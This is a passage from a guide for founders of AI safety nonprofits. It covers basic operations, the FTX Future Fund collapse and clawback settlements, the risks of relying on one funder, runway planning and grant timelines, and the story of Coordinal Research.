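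**Bank account and bookkeeping.** Founders who pay for computing on a personal card soon lose track of what the organization has spent. If they mix restricted funds with other money, they may promise the same dollars twice. They may not notice these problems until the annual return, which American nonprofits must file by the 15th day of the fifth month after their financial year ends, even if their application for exemption is still pending. A group that misses three returns in a row automatically loses its exemption. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, hired an agency called Impact Ops to build a dashboard showing its fund balances and how long each would last. A former manager said that this freed up the staff for other work. The remark appears in Impact Ops' *Lessons learned from two years*, which describes the agency's own services, so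 it is more useful as an example of the need than as evidence of the agency's quality.

**Payroll and contracts.** Founders can easily make the mistake of calling everyone a contractor. If a contractor legally counts as an employee, the organization may owe back wages and fines. This usually comes to light when the person leaves or a tax office asks questions. Founders should also put pay and notice periods in writing, because unclear terms cause many of the later disputes with staff. Remote groups also have to deal with different employment rules in each country. AI Safety Info, which answers questions about AI risk online, credits Ashgro with helping it work out how to pay a global team.

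**Intellectual property.** In the United States, a contractor usually keeps the copyright in code or text unless a written agreement transfers it. This causes no trouble until the contractor leaves, an investor asks who owns the software, or a developer wants to use it. Mehta's split from a second cofounder in early 2026 was friendly, but agreeing on intellectual property and fair compensation still took time and money. Having everyone sign a one-page intellectual property assignment on the first day is cheaper than negotiating after a split.

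**Insurance.** Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs if someone sues board members over their decisions. Organizations often notice a missing policy before anyone sues, when a board candidate asks about cover or a venue requires proof of insurance for a workshop. British employers must also insure against staff injury from the day they hire their first employee.

**Data protection.** Even a small training program can collect hundreds of applications, including CVs, references and reviewers' candid notes. Under British and European law, applicants can ask to see what an organization has recorded about them, and the organization must usually report a serious leak to the regulator within 72 hours. A group may not notice that it lacks rules on access and deletion until a rejected applicant asks for their file. Deciding who can read applications and when to delete them takes an afternoon.

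Founders often leave visas until they have chosen a candidate, but an employer may need a registered entity, a payroll and official permission before it can sponsor anyone, so the candidate may accept and then be unable to start. At Coordinal, Mehta and Thibodeau held back some of their $125,000 partly because they were unsure whether Thibodeau, a Canadian citizen, would be able to work. Any group that expects to hire abroad should check visa requirements when it chooses its legal form, because a fiscal sponsor that already employs foreign staff may solve the problem.

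### Four traps in the first year

In June 2026 an operations specialist listed four traps for new AI safety organizations. The first is having no governance, meaning no board, decision rights or basic policies. The second is putting off dull foundations such as compliance and financial procedures. The third is having no routine for coordinating work, so everything passes through one person. The fourth is hiring in the wrong order, filling the most visible gap first when an operations hire would free the researchers to do research.

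The author had spent 12 years building operations for young nonprofits in other sectors, admitted having no first-hand stories from AI safety organizations, and asked readers to correct any misreading of the field. The author also offered to talk to founders about this kind of work. The list is therefore an informed guess about AI safety organizations, though accounts from the field support parts of it.

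The coordination trap has the clearest support. The organizer of an alignment program of up to five weeks reported that only about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part, and blamed this on a disorganized start that came two weeks late. The first 300 applicants had been promised personal feedback, but the organizer was the only person able to write it. A colleague's custom review software then took several days to fix. The organizer later lightened the schedule by replacing weekly progress meetings with a one-on-one call with each teammate.

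The evidence on hiring order is weaker. Mehta described working as organization builder, research engineer and cloud engineer at once, often alone and while fundraising, which fits the specialist's warning. But Mehta also said that large AI companies had built similar tools faster and that Coordinal had shown its work to too few people. An operations lead would not have fixed either problem, and $125,000 was not enough to hire one.

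### What can wait, and when to hire for operations

Administration can easily take up much of a small team's time. If three founders each lose one day a week for six months, they lose 78 working days, more than three and a half months of one person's time. Mehta wondered whether it would have been better to have no organization and to work on independent funding with a loose affiliation. This is a serious option for a group testing a single idea, because it avoids most of the tasks above and the founders can still set up an entity once they know the idea is worth it.

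Founders who do all the setup work themselves seem to lose a lot of time that outside help could save. Formation Research's founder spent only about 5% of working time on legal matters, because BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, helped at the start, and Impact Ops handled the sponsorship, the later separation and the contracts. The founder still needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress on the organization. The evidence for the time saved is a single estimate from a grateful client.

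Most small groups should buy this help from part-time specialists before hiring anyone. The sponsorship specialist at Rethink Priorities described an organization that needs 2,000 hours of operations work in a year, spread evenly over compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting. Four part-time experts would probably do it better and more cheaply than one full-time generalist, because few people are good at all four. The specialist's team sells such services, but the reasoning seems sound for accounting and legal work.

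An organization that hires outside experts still needs someone to direct them, for example by telling the accountant which grant paid for what or reminding the lawyer about a contract. If this takes a founder a day a week even with contractors in place, the group probably needs an operations lead. It probably also needs one if it is about to double in size, since the new staff will all need contracts, payroll and equipment at once. The $1 million budget that Mehta sent to Coefficient Giving included a half-time chief operating officer for a team of about five, which is a plausible starting point.

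Until then, a group can do without a trademark, a long staff handbook, board committees and elaborate software. Astera's *How to start a nonprofit* (2025), which introduces a long operations playbook by Impact Ops, advises overwhelmed founders to start with the minimum the law requires. A sponsored project can also put off forming its own legal entity, as long as its sponsor is stable and the project still fits the sponsor's purpose. Sentient Futures' experience suggests watching that fit closely, because separating gets harder as the project and its sponsor share more accounts.

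Founders shouldn't put off opening a separate bank account, signing agreements on pay and ownership, handling payroll taxes, buying compulsory insurance, or getting permission to work. They also shouldn't put off filings, whose deadlines apply even if the group has no results yet. None of these takes very long at the start, and most become much more expensive once someone has left or a deadline has passed.

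## Depending on one funder: the FTX Future Fund collapse and since

In 2022, the founder of an AI safety nonprofit could apply to two very large donors, Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund closed after nine months, and some of its grantees spent the next two years finding out how much of the money they would have to return.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million by the end of the year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to ambitious projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it with a small team that included William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. According to *Future Fund*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the fund made around $100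 million in grants before it shut down.

AI safety was only one of the Future Fund's causes. The fund promised $6.6 million to Redwood Research. FTX money also went to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco ($6.5 million), and to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (about $4 million). Together these come to about $17 million, or a sixth of $100 million. AI safety's share was probably higher, because the fund also supported individuals and small projects. Other large grants went to organizations close to the fund's own team. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

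In early November 2022, FTX ran out of money to repay its customers. On 10 November, the Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter (Fortune, 2022). They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants, and they questioned whether the business funding them had been legitimate. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### Promised grants and paid grants

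Grantees still waiting for their money when the Future Fund collapsed never received it. Redwood lost $6.6 million, about what it spent in a year on its own operations and research, excluding the shared office. It could fall back on a second $10 million from Coefficient Giving, also granted in 2022, but after that nearly all its money came from one funder.

Grantees that already had their money risked losing it, because FTX owed its customers billions and the bankruptcy estate could try to recover what FTX had given away. The estate consists of the managers and lawyers who collect a failed company's assets for its creditors. In October 2023 it went to court for information about the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. It was not yet suing for the money.

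### What an estate can recover

Soon after the collapse, *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* explained to worried grantees the two main ways a bankruptcy estate can recover past payments under American law. One covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX means from 13 August 2022. The other, a fraudulent conveyance claim, reaches back two years, and some state laws reach further. The Future Fund was only nine months old, so all its payments fell within the two-year window.

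A "fraudulent conveyance" claim concerns the payer's fraud or insolvency, not the recipient's. The estate has to show either that the payer meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return for the payment. A charitable grant gives the donor nothing it could sell to repay its customers, so a grantee who suspected nothing can lose the case.

The FTX estate can claim back a grant even after the recipient has spent it. Suppose a research group received $500,000 in April 2022 and had spent $450,000 of it on salaries by November. The estate can claim the full $500,000, not just the remaining $50,000, because the claim is for what FTX paid out. A company that had sold FTX $500,000 worth of computers could argue that FTX got equal value in return, but the research group can't, because its work benefited the public and not FTX. Proving that the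 money went to real charitable work may help the group in negotiations, but it might still have to repay a large part of the grant out of gifts from later donors.

Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, but only for donations from individuals, within limits, and not if the donor intended to defraud creditors. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought extending it to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement, and noted that several judges had asked for a change in the law after ruling against nonprofits. A commenter who appeared to know the law disagreed, arguing that if gifts from companies were safe, managers who saw bankruptcy coming could give the remaining cash to their favorite charities. The charities would get some use out of the money, but the donor's victims would get nothing. The commenter was more open to protecting charities if the donor company had passed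 a proper audit, since that would at least reward grantees for asking about one.

An estate normally has two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue, so FTX's deadline passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, American grantees should now be safe unless the estate filed a complaint against them in time or they signed a tolling agreement, which stops the clock while the two sides negotiate. A letter demanding the money does not stop the clock. Other countries may allow longer. One grantee in New Zealand was waiting out a six-year limit but wasn't very worried, because the estate seemed unlikely to hire local lawyers over a small grant. Another small grantee waited for the American deadline to pass and then gave the whole grant to global health and poverty charities.

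The estate could continue suits it had filed before the deadline, but in July 2025 it agreed to drop six against political organizations over roughly $28.75 million in donations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025).

### Two ways of settling

Effective Ventures paid back its 2022 money in full. Replying to Habryka in *Habryka's quick takes*, a commenter went through the court papers for the American charity, which accounted for $22.5 million of the $26.8 million total. Most of that money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented young people, and roughly $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. In exchange, the FTX estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which the commenter thought it would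 have struggled to win. The court papers also described suing the many small groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures as uneconomical, so a small grantee could avoid repayment mainly because the legal costs would exceed its grant. BERI, an older nonprofit that supports university researchers working on extreme risks, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

Lightcone's team had run LessWrong since 2017, but it grew quickly during the FTX boom and received the FTX Future Fund's money through a fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of that money, and by early 2023 it had run out of cash. Its head, Oliver Habryka, asked Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to repay FTX's creditors. Coefficient Giving declined, and the Survival and Flourishing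 Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

Habryka left some of the estate's letters unanswered. He spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait before replying. He later thought this advice was something of a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, most of what it had, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer.

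The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, a company named after a hotel that Lightcone had bought, and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. among the defendants. Habryka had registered Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. as a nonprofit for future projects, and by his account it had never done anything except receive a $50 deposit. The estate also wanted $1 million that FTX had put into escrow for the hotel purchase. The sale closed a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company then could not reach anyone at FTX to return the deposit. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned that money.

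The two sides settled for $1.7 million. In Lightcone's fundraising appeal of late 2024, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had given back around half of its FTX money and spent another 15% on legal fees, keeping roughly a third, and that the case had taken most of his energy for a year. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund's parent organization paid the settlement as a kind of advance. Tallinn expected to hold back half of the fund's future grants to Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. Not counting Habryka's time, fighting the case cost Lightcone less than repaying everything would have.

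Some people thought grantees had a moral duty to return the money without waiting for a lawsuit. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argues that any spending plan agreed with Bankman-Fried or his delegates was illegitimate, so a grantee couldn't just carry on with it. The FAQ on the EA Forum had advised people not to spend the money for the next few days, and not to send it back for the moment because a grantee who paid outside the proper legal channels might have to pay again. A grantee with money left could follow both the moral argument and the FAQ's advice by freezing the money, hiring a lawyer and offering it to the estate. Lightcone couldn't do this because it had no grant money left.

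### Who pays for AI safety now

The collapse left Coefficient Giving well ahead of every other philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its exact share in 2025 or 2026 depends heavily on whether the total includes government grants, investment in startups and unannounced gifts. The share of an organization's budget that comes from one donor matters more to its founder and is easier to establish. At Redwood it was about 94% in early 2023.

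Lightcone lost its second large funder soon after the first. Coefficient Giving makes many of its grants with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By Habryka's account, Good Ventures will no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. He attributed this to worries about Moskovitz's reputation, and wrote that the foundation avoids projects that do almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. This is a disappointed grantee's account of a donor's motives. If it is right, Lightcone lost the funding because of the donors' concerns, even though Habryka believed that most Coefficient Giving staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

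Only one of Lightcone's three main funders remained, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and half of its future grants were already promised to the settlement. Habryka estimated, very roughly, that a sixth of the funding he had relied on in 2022 was still available. Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million.

Individual donors covered part of the gap. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in crypto, gave Lightcone Infrastructure $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone has since relied mostly on private donors. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155 of its $2 million goal, not counting any gifts made by other routes. Lightcone had expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

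Newer money is coming from UK AISI and may soon come from dozens of other philanthropists. Some people in the field also hope for large gifts from Anthropic employees once they can sell their shares. This should make grants easier to get, but it may reduce dependence less than one would expect from the number of donors, because so few advisers vet the proposals. If much of the new money comes from Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price could leave many donors with less to give at once. Grantees would then have to find other money quickly, even without any fraud or clawbacks.

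### A funder on the board

The anonymous critics objected that Coefficient Giving's co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board and that the funder had staff in Constellation. They also said that another board member was married to one of the funder's grantmakers, and that two of Redwood's leaders were, or had been, in relationships with a grantmaker there. Coefficient Giving paid Redwood for the office space, and had given it its first $10 million in 2021, when the group had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. The critics suspected that poorly controlled conflicts of interest partly explained why such a young organization received so much.

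The commenter who defended the board seat as ordinary oversight noted that after FTX collapsed, observers criticized its venture capital investors for not having taken seats on its board. A director can see the budget and staff departures and press for changes before the money is gone, while a grantmaker without a board seat may learn of the same problems from a report a year later.

The reply deals well with the board seat, but not with the marriage or the shared office. The comparison with investors also doesn't fully hold. An investor who is too lenient with a company loses money and eventually finds out, but a grantmaker can renew a nonprofit's grant, and the renewal looks like evidence that the first grant was a good idea. The critics also said that Redwood had little reason to write up its research for evaluators without personal contacts at Redwood, because Coefficient Giving already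 knew its plans so well.

The usual remedy is for people with a personal tie to recuse themselves from the funding decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies this strictly. Around half of the people who recommend its grants have had to abstain on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff, and Habryka says this substantially reduces what Lightcone gets. In a field this small, the people who know an organization well are often its friends, so a strict rule excludes informed judges along with biased ones. A looser rule seems sensible for a funder's representative on an organization's board, who could tell colleagues what they know while someone without personal ties decides on the next grant.

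None of these rules would have helped with FTX, because the problem was in the donor's accounts. Grantees could hardly have found it when the exchange's investors had missed it.

### How much of this is the founder's fault

Redwood could have avoided depending on one donor only by staying much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $1.27 million. To keep Coefficient Giving's share to half or less, Redwood would have had to accept no more than $1.27 million from it and run on about $2.5 million instead of $21 million. It is hard to call the larger sum a mistake for that reason alone, although the critics had other reasons for thinking it was too much too soon.

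More donors also bring more interruptions. Suppose each donor has a one in ten chance of stopping in any year, independently of the others. A group with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its funding that year. A group with three equal donors has only a 0.1% chance of losing everything, but a 27% chance of losing at least a third of its income. The much lower risk of closing is usually worth the extra interruptions. Real donors are less independent than this, because they know one another, read the same criticism and may back away from the same scandal.

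Founders have more control over the commitments they make while they are well funded. Lightcone bought its Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and visiting researchers. FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Habryka never planned for the campus to cover its own costs. Pollock, an outside observer, pointed out in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that Lightcone had been getting more than $7 million a year, apparently with few restrictions, and had spent it.

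The purchase left Lightcone with costs it could not cut. Of the $3 million it needed for the following year, $2 million was for two mortgage interest payments, one of them postponed from 2024. When a reader asked about spending less, Habryka estimated that letting go of all the specialist software engineers and a third of the core staff would reduce spending by at most about 20%. Lightcone's main options were to raise the money or default, whereas an organization that rents its office and hires slowly can shrink when a donor leaves.

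Lighthaven took in about $1.8 million in 2024, more than the $1 million Habryka had projected, but higher running costs used up the difference. In 2025 it needed around $500,000 in donations. Paying customers are another way to diversify income, but most research groups have nothing comparable to sell. Buying the hotel was still a large risk in 2022, because Lightcone took on a fixed yearly bill while its income depended on three donors' continued support.

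Habryka also said he had made a mistake by putting too little effort into his relationships with all but the very largest donors. He could have changed this, unlike the number of big funders, and LessWrong readers were willing to give when he finally asked. One donor opened the late 2024 campaign with $150,000, and commenters under the appeal reported gifts of $10 to $25,000. Lightcone would still have needed 120 gifts of $25,000 to reach $3 million.

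## Planning runway and the time spent on fundraising

Lightcone had few options after its donors left, partly because it couldn't cut its costs quickly. Founders who know their runway can act sooner. Besides restricted funds, they need to subtract the money that would pay for closing the organization if the next grant never comes. The formula is:

runway = (cash − restricted funds − closing reserve) / net burn

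Suppose a research nonprofit has $900,000 in the bank and a net burn of $75,000 a month. A donor restricted $200,000 to a project that the group has not started, and the founders keep $150,000 in reserve for closing, so they can spend $550,000, which lasts 7.3 months. If a grant decision takes six months, they have just under six weeks to apply, or about five if the money takes a few days to arrive. Founders who divided the full balance by the monthly burn would get 12 months, think they could wait six months, and apply more than four months too late.

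Young groups are especially likely to make this mistake because their funding is more restricted. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work set a higher standard for general support, which a grantee can spend as it likes, than for project grants. The funder usually gave general support to organizations with a proven record.

Restricted money extends runway once the project begins, if the donor's purpose covers the group's existing costs. Suppose the project starts after two months and pays $25,000 a month toward existing salaries. The group spends $150,000 of its unrestricted money in the first two months. The other $400,000 then lasts eight months at $50,000 a month, so the runway is ten months. If the project needs new staff instead, the restricted grant pays for them and the runway stays at 7.3 months.

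Hiring also raises net burn. Two new researchers who cost $15,000 a month each would bring it to $105,000 a month and cut the runway to 5.2 months, which is shorter than the wait for a funding decision. Founders should therefore include planned hires in their runway calculation before they make any offers.

### How much to keep for closing

The closing reserve should cover what the group would owe if it shut down. In the example, salaries cost $60,000 a month. Two months of notice and severance come to $120,000, and the other $30,000 pays for the accountant, final filings and ending the lease. A group with longer notice periods or a long lease needs more. Coefficient Giving listed "appropriate runway" as evidence of responsible financial management, but did not specify a number of months.

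A larger reserve also reduces the research the group can do, by one month for every extra $75,000. This matters more to people who expect powerful AI soon. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking argued that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason not to hoard a year's income, but a weaker reason to skip the closing reserve, because the staff would bear the loss if the founders guessed wrong.

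### What the main funders give first, and how fast

Manifund's *Find funding fast* reported that some AI safety funders take months to decide and others only days. The table gives figures as of 1 November 2026, mostly from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is one of the funders the bulletin describes, and many of the decision times are the funders' own targets. The figures for Project Tailwind, a call for founders that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, come from Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The figure for the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quicker Speculation Grants comes from an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

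| Funder and program | Usual size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200,000–$2 million for 9–18 months | "Rapid" after a pitch meeting; some applicants get no reply |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | Not stated | Within three months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Speculation Grants | Up to about $400,000 | Faster than the main round; no figure |
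| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Average of about $550,000, including repeat grantees | More than five months in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet published | About two months planned for the first round; aims for two to three weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days |
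| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 for 6–12 months | About four weeks |
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Five days on average |
| Manifund, Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |

Several of these programs are new. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, pools money from several donors and pays part-time evaluators to recommend grants. The GTR AI Safety Fund began in September with a €50 million commitment from the German investor Jan Beckers. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August. Coefficient Giving takes applications to its capacity-building program at any time, but its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says the program isn't mainly for direct research, so a research group can't count on it.

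The fastest grants are small. A $20,000 Rapid Grant would fund the example group for eight days, and the largest usual grant from the Transformative AI Fund would fund it for two months. An organization with a net burn of $75,000 a month will probably need a grant from one of the two largest programs, and should plan around their schedules.

Average response times can also mislead, so founders should plan for slow decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reported a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. But *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, by someone who has raised money for several projects, described the fund's responsiveness as historically poor. Both may be right, since half of all applicants wait longer than the median and the fund may have slowed down later.

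Funders also close programs. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting AI governance proposals in January 2026 because it wanted its staff to look for promising work themselves. In February it stopped accepting proposals for AI forecasting tools and then began winding down the fund that supported them, according to its *Request for Proposals* on that topic. It still reviewed the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. A founder who plans to apply in June has reason to check in January whether the program will still be open.

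### When to apply, and to how many funders

In the example, the founders have time for only one six-month decision. If they apply to one funder, wait for its refusal and then try another, they run out of money before the second reply, so they need to apply to several at once. If three funders each had an independent 40% chance of saying yes, the chance of at least one yes would be 78%.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. One commenter recalled a Survival and Flourishing Fund grantmaker writing that they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. To reward early decisions, the commenter proposed that a large funder who later supports a project should repay the small funder who went first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already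 does something similar for the people who choose its Speculation Grants. Until this is common, founders can help a little by telling each funder what the others have decided and what the project would do with a partial grant.

More funders also take more of the founders' time. Suppose the group needs $900,000 a year, each application takes a week, two in five succeed, and each grant then requires a week of reporting. Three grants of $300,000 would take seven or eight applications, or between ten and eleven weeks including the reports. Nine grants of $100,000 would take about 31 weeks, which is most of one founder's year. Two or three large funders, with small grants to fill gaps, therefore seem more practical for a young group than many donors.

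Older organizations can more easily raise large sums from a variety of funders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

Funders' estimates of how long an application takes probably leave out much of the work. Coefficient Giving suggested one hour for the first form on AI governance and two to six for a full proposal, assuming applicants already knew what they wanted to do. For a new group, working that out takes most of the time. Ronak Mehta of Coordinal Research found such limits unrealistic, and once spent about three hours on one email to a funder, which worked.

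An organization that starts fundraising too late can ask for bridge funding, a short grant to keep it open until a larger grant arrives. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund specializes in these gaps, and the fundraiser praised its speed in a review, but it has no open application form. A last-minute public appeal, such as the Center for AI Policy's final one, requires donors to decide faster than many of them can.

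### Promised grants

Founders should not count a promised grant as cash. The FTX Future Fund's grantees learned this when FTX collapsed, but ordinary grants can also shrink or disappear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its main recommendations on 30 September 2026. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for one researcher, who had already received a Speculation Grant, citing public statements that its funders found objectionable. Within about two weeks, the total recommended in the round had fallen by roughly $1.4 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process had also admitted that, because of problems in the round, some applications never got the money its evaluators had recommended.

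Other promised funding comes with conditions. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, but $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution has $108 million to plan with for now, since counting on the rest would mean assuming that hiring will go well.

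The example group, with a 90% chance of getting a $300,000 grant, will have 11.3 months of runway if the grant arrives and 7.3 if it doesn't. Counting the grant as $270,000 in cash gives 10.9 months, but the group will never have exactly that runway. Founders can use the 11.3-month figure to plan research and the 7.3-month figure to decide whether to sign a lease or offer someone a job.

### What to cut first

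The example group spends $60,000 a month on salaries, $10,000 on computing, and $5,000 on the office and travel. Halving computing and cutting $2,000 of travel would extend its runway from 7.3 months to 8.1. Cutting all spending except salaries would extend it to 9.2 months, but the researchers would have no computers to run experiments on. Large savings have to come from cutting salaries, which takes time because staff need notice and often severance.

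The first things to cut are therefore plans, such as hires not yet made and events not yet booked, followed by side projects that would not help the group's main work or its next application. Spending on computing should stay while it produces results a funder would want to see. If the money still won't last until the next funding decision, letting one person go in the second month saves much more than waiting until the sixth. Coordinal kept its costs down in its first year, but Mehta later thought it had saved on the wrong thing.

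### Coordinal Research

Coordinal's founders wanted researchers to be able to give their system tasks such as replicating a paper's result with one change. The system would set up a cloud computer, gather background material, write the code, run the experiments, and return a report with a record of its work. Mehta expected AI to speed up research anyway and wanted safety work to benefit early.

Mehta had left a job as a machine learning engineer in late 2024, after finishing MATS, and joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations. Jacques Thibodeau joined the project in early 2025. They spent much of the next six months on grant applications and a prototype. They applied to the British research agency ARIA, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, but none of them awarded a grant.

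Coordinal Research also asked for money publicly on Manifund. It sought a minimum sum for computing, at roughly $100 per research task, and a larger sum to pay the team for six months. The founders were confident that good demonstrations would persuade other funders within three months. Their first $10,000 came through Manifund, but Mehta was spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings. Funders took about six months to decide, with no contact in between.

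One funder who saw the prototype advised Mehta to improve the interface. Mehta began building a web application, which took much more engineering than an ordinary website because each project needed its own computer. In April 2025, someone from a shared office reintroduced Mehta to a funder who had turned Coordinal down at Catalyze. That funder and a few others invested $125,000 in return for shares if the company later raised money from investors. Manifund's donors got a similar agreement, under which Manifund would share any proceeds among them.

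Mehta estimated that more than half of the money would go to computing and contractors, and that the rest couldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. The rest was less than $62,500, or at most about $5,200 a month for each person over six months. The founders were also careful with the money because they might change direction and wanted enough for computing for the next round of fundraising. They ran workshops for MATS, which Mehta thought were not very successful, and in September joined an accelerator for startups. There they learned that investors mostly wanted security products, and building those would have meant giving up much of the safety plan. Mehta found nonprofit funding no easier to get, since there was "effectively one big funder" to convince.

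After parting from Thibodeau and then from a second cofounder, Mehta made a last attempt alone in early 2026. It included a test on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks made by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. Coordinal's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over a month, with about 17 full runs and $30,000 of computing. Mehta judged that six of the seven tasks reliably gave real results, without technical faults or tricks to fool the scoring. These are Mehta's own figures and exclude outliers. Newer models soon matched or beat them, according to results published by the models' developers.

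The web application did worse. A friend who tried it in February couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving had been in talks since December and wanted a budget for a group that would automate the replication of research. Mehta proposed $1 million for a year, a quarter of it for computing. Coefficient Giving said no in April, citing too little research experience.

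Larger companies had meanwhile built much of what Coordinal offered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had replaced an early version of Coordinal's system, and Mehta's tool for running several coding agents side by side had more or less become a Claude Code feature. Mehta left the company dormant and began doing contract work.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its decisions. In September 2026 it reported that most grants need approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and that it had approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. That example shows how fast it can be with a famous applicant. Project Tailwind, which opened five months after Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down, offers up to $2 million to teams that are still testing an idea. That would have covered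 Mehta's budget, but a shorter wait would not have given Mehta more research experience.

### Whether a small grant can be worse than none

Looking back, Mehta suggested that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because it keeps founders "alive enough to keep trying" but can't pay for what they are trying to build. Mehta wanted enough money to go at least 6 to 12 months without thinking about fundraising.

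The argument depends on what the founder would otherwise do. Suppose a project needs $500,000 and, if fully funded, would be worth $1 million more than it costs. A founder receives $100,000 and spends a year on the project while trying to raise the rest, instead of taking a job that would be worth $200,000 to the field. The grant and the lost year together cost $300,000, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of raising the rest is above 30%. Mehta estimated that the three jobs done at Coordinal would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates, but nobody would have paid one person for all three, so the lost year was worth less than that.

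Suppose the founder spends $25,000 on a three-month test and then stops unless the rest of the funding arrives. The grant and the founder's time together cost $75,000, so a 7.5% chance of success is enough to justify the test, as long as three months can produce something funders will accept as evidence. In this example, the length of the attempt matters more than the size of the grant.

EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, defends small first grants. Starting a project usually means months of uncertain fundraising for people who could take a safe job instead, and EA Funds argues that reliable early money lets more of them try. It thinks a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that larger funders rarely make grants of that size. It calls this approach hits-based giving and expects only occasional large successes.

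Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes some successful grants made by people to whom Manifund gives a budget to spend on their own judgment. One grant paid the researcher Robert Long $7,200 to spend five weeks working on AI consciousness instead of job hunting. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has raised more than $2 million. Another grant gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first funding. Neuronpedia now provides tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use to study their models' internal workings.

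Timaeus began as a six-month project on how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the money let the team start months earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution.

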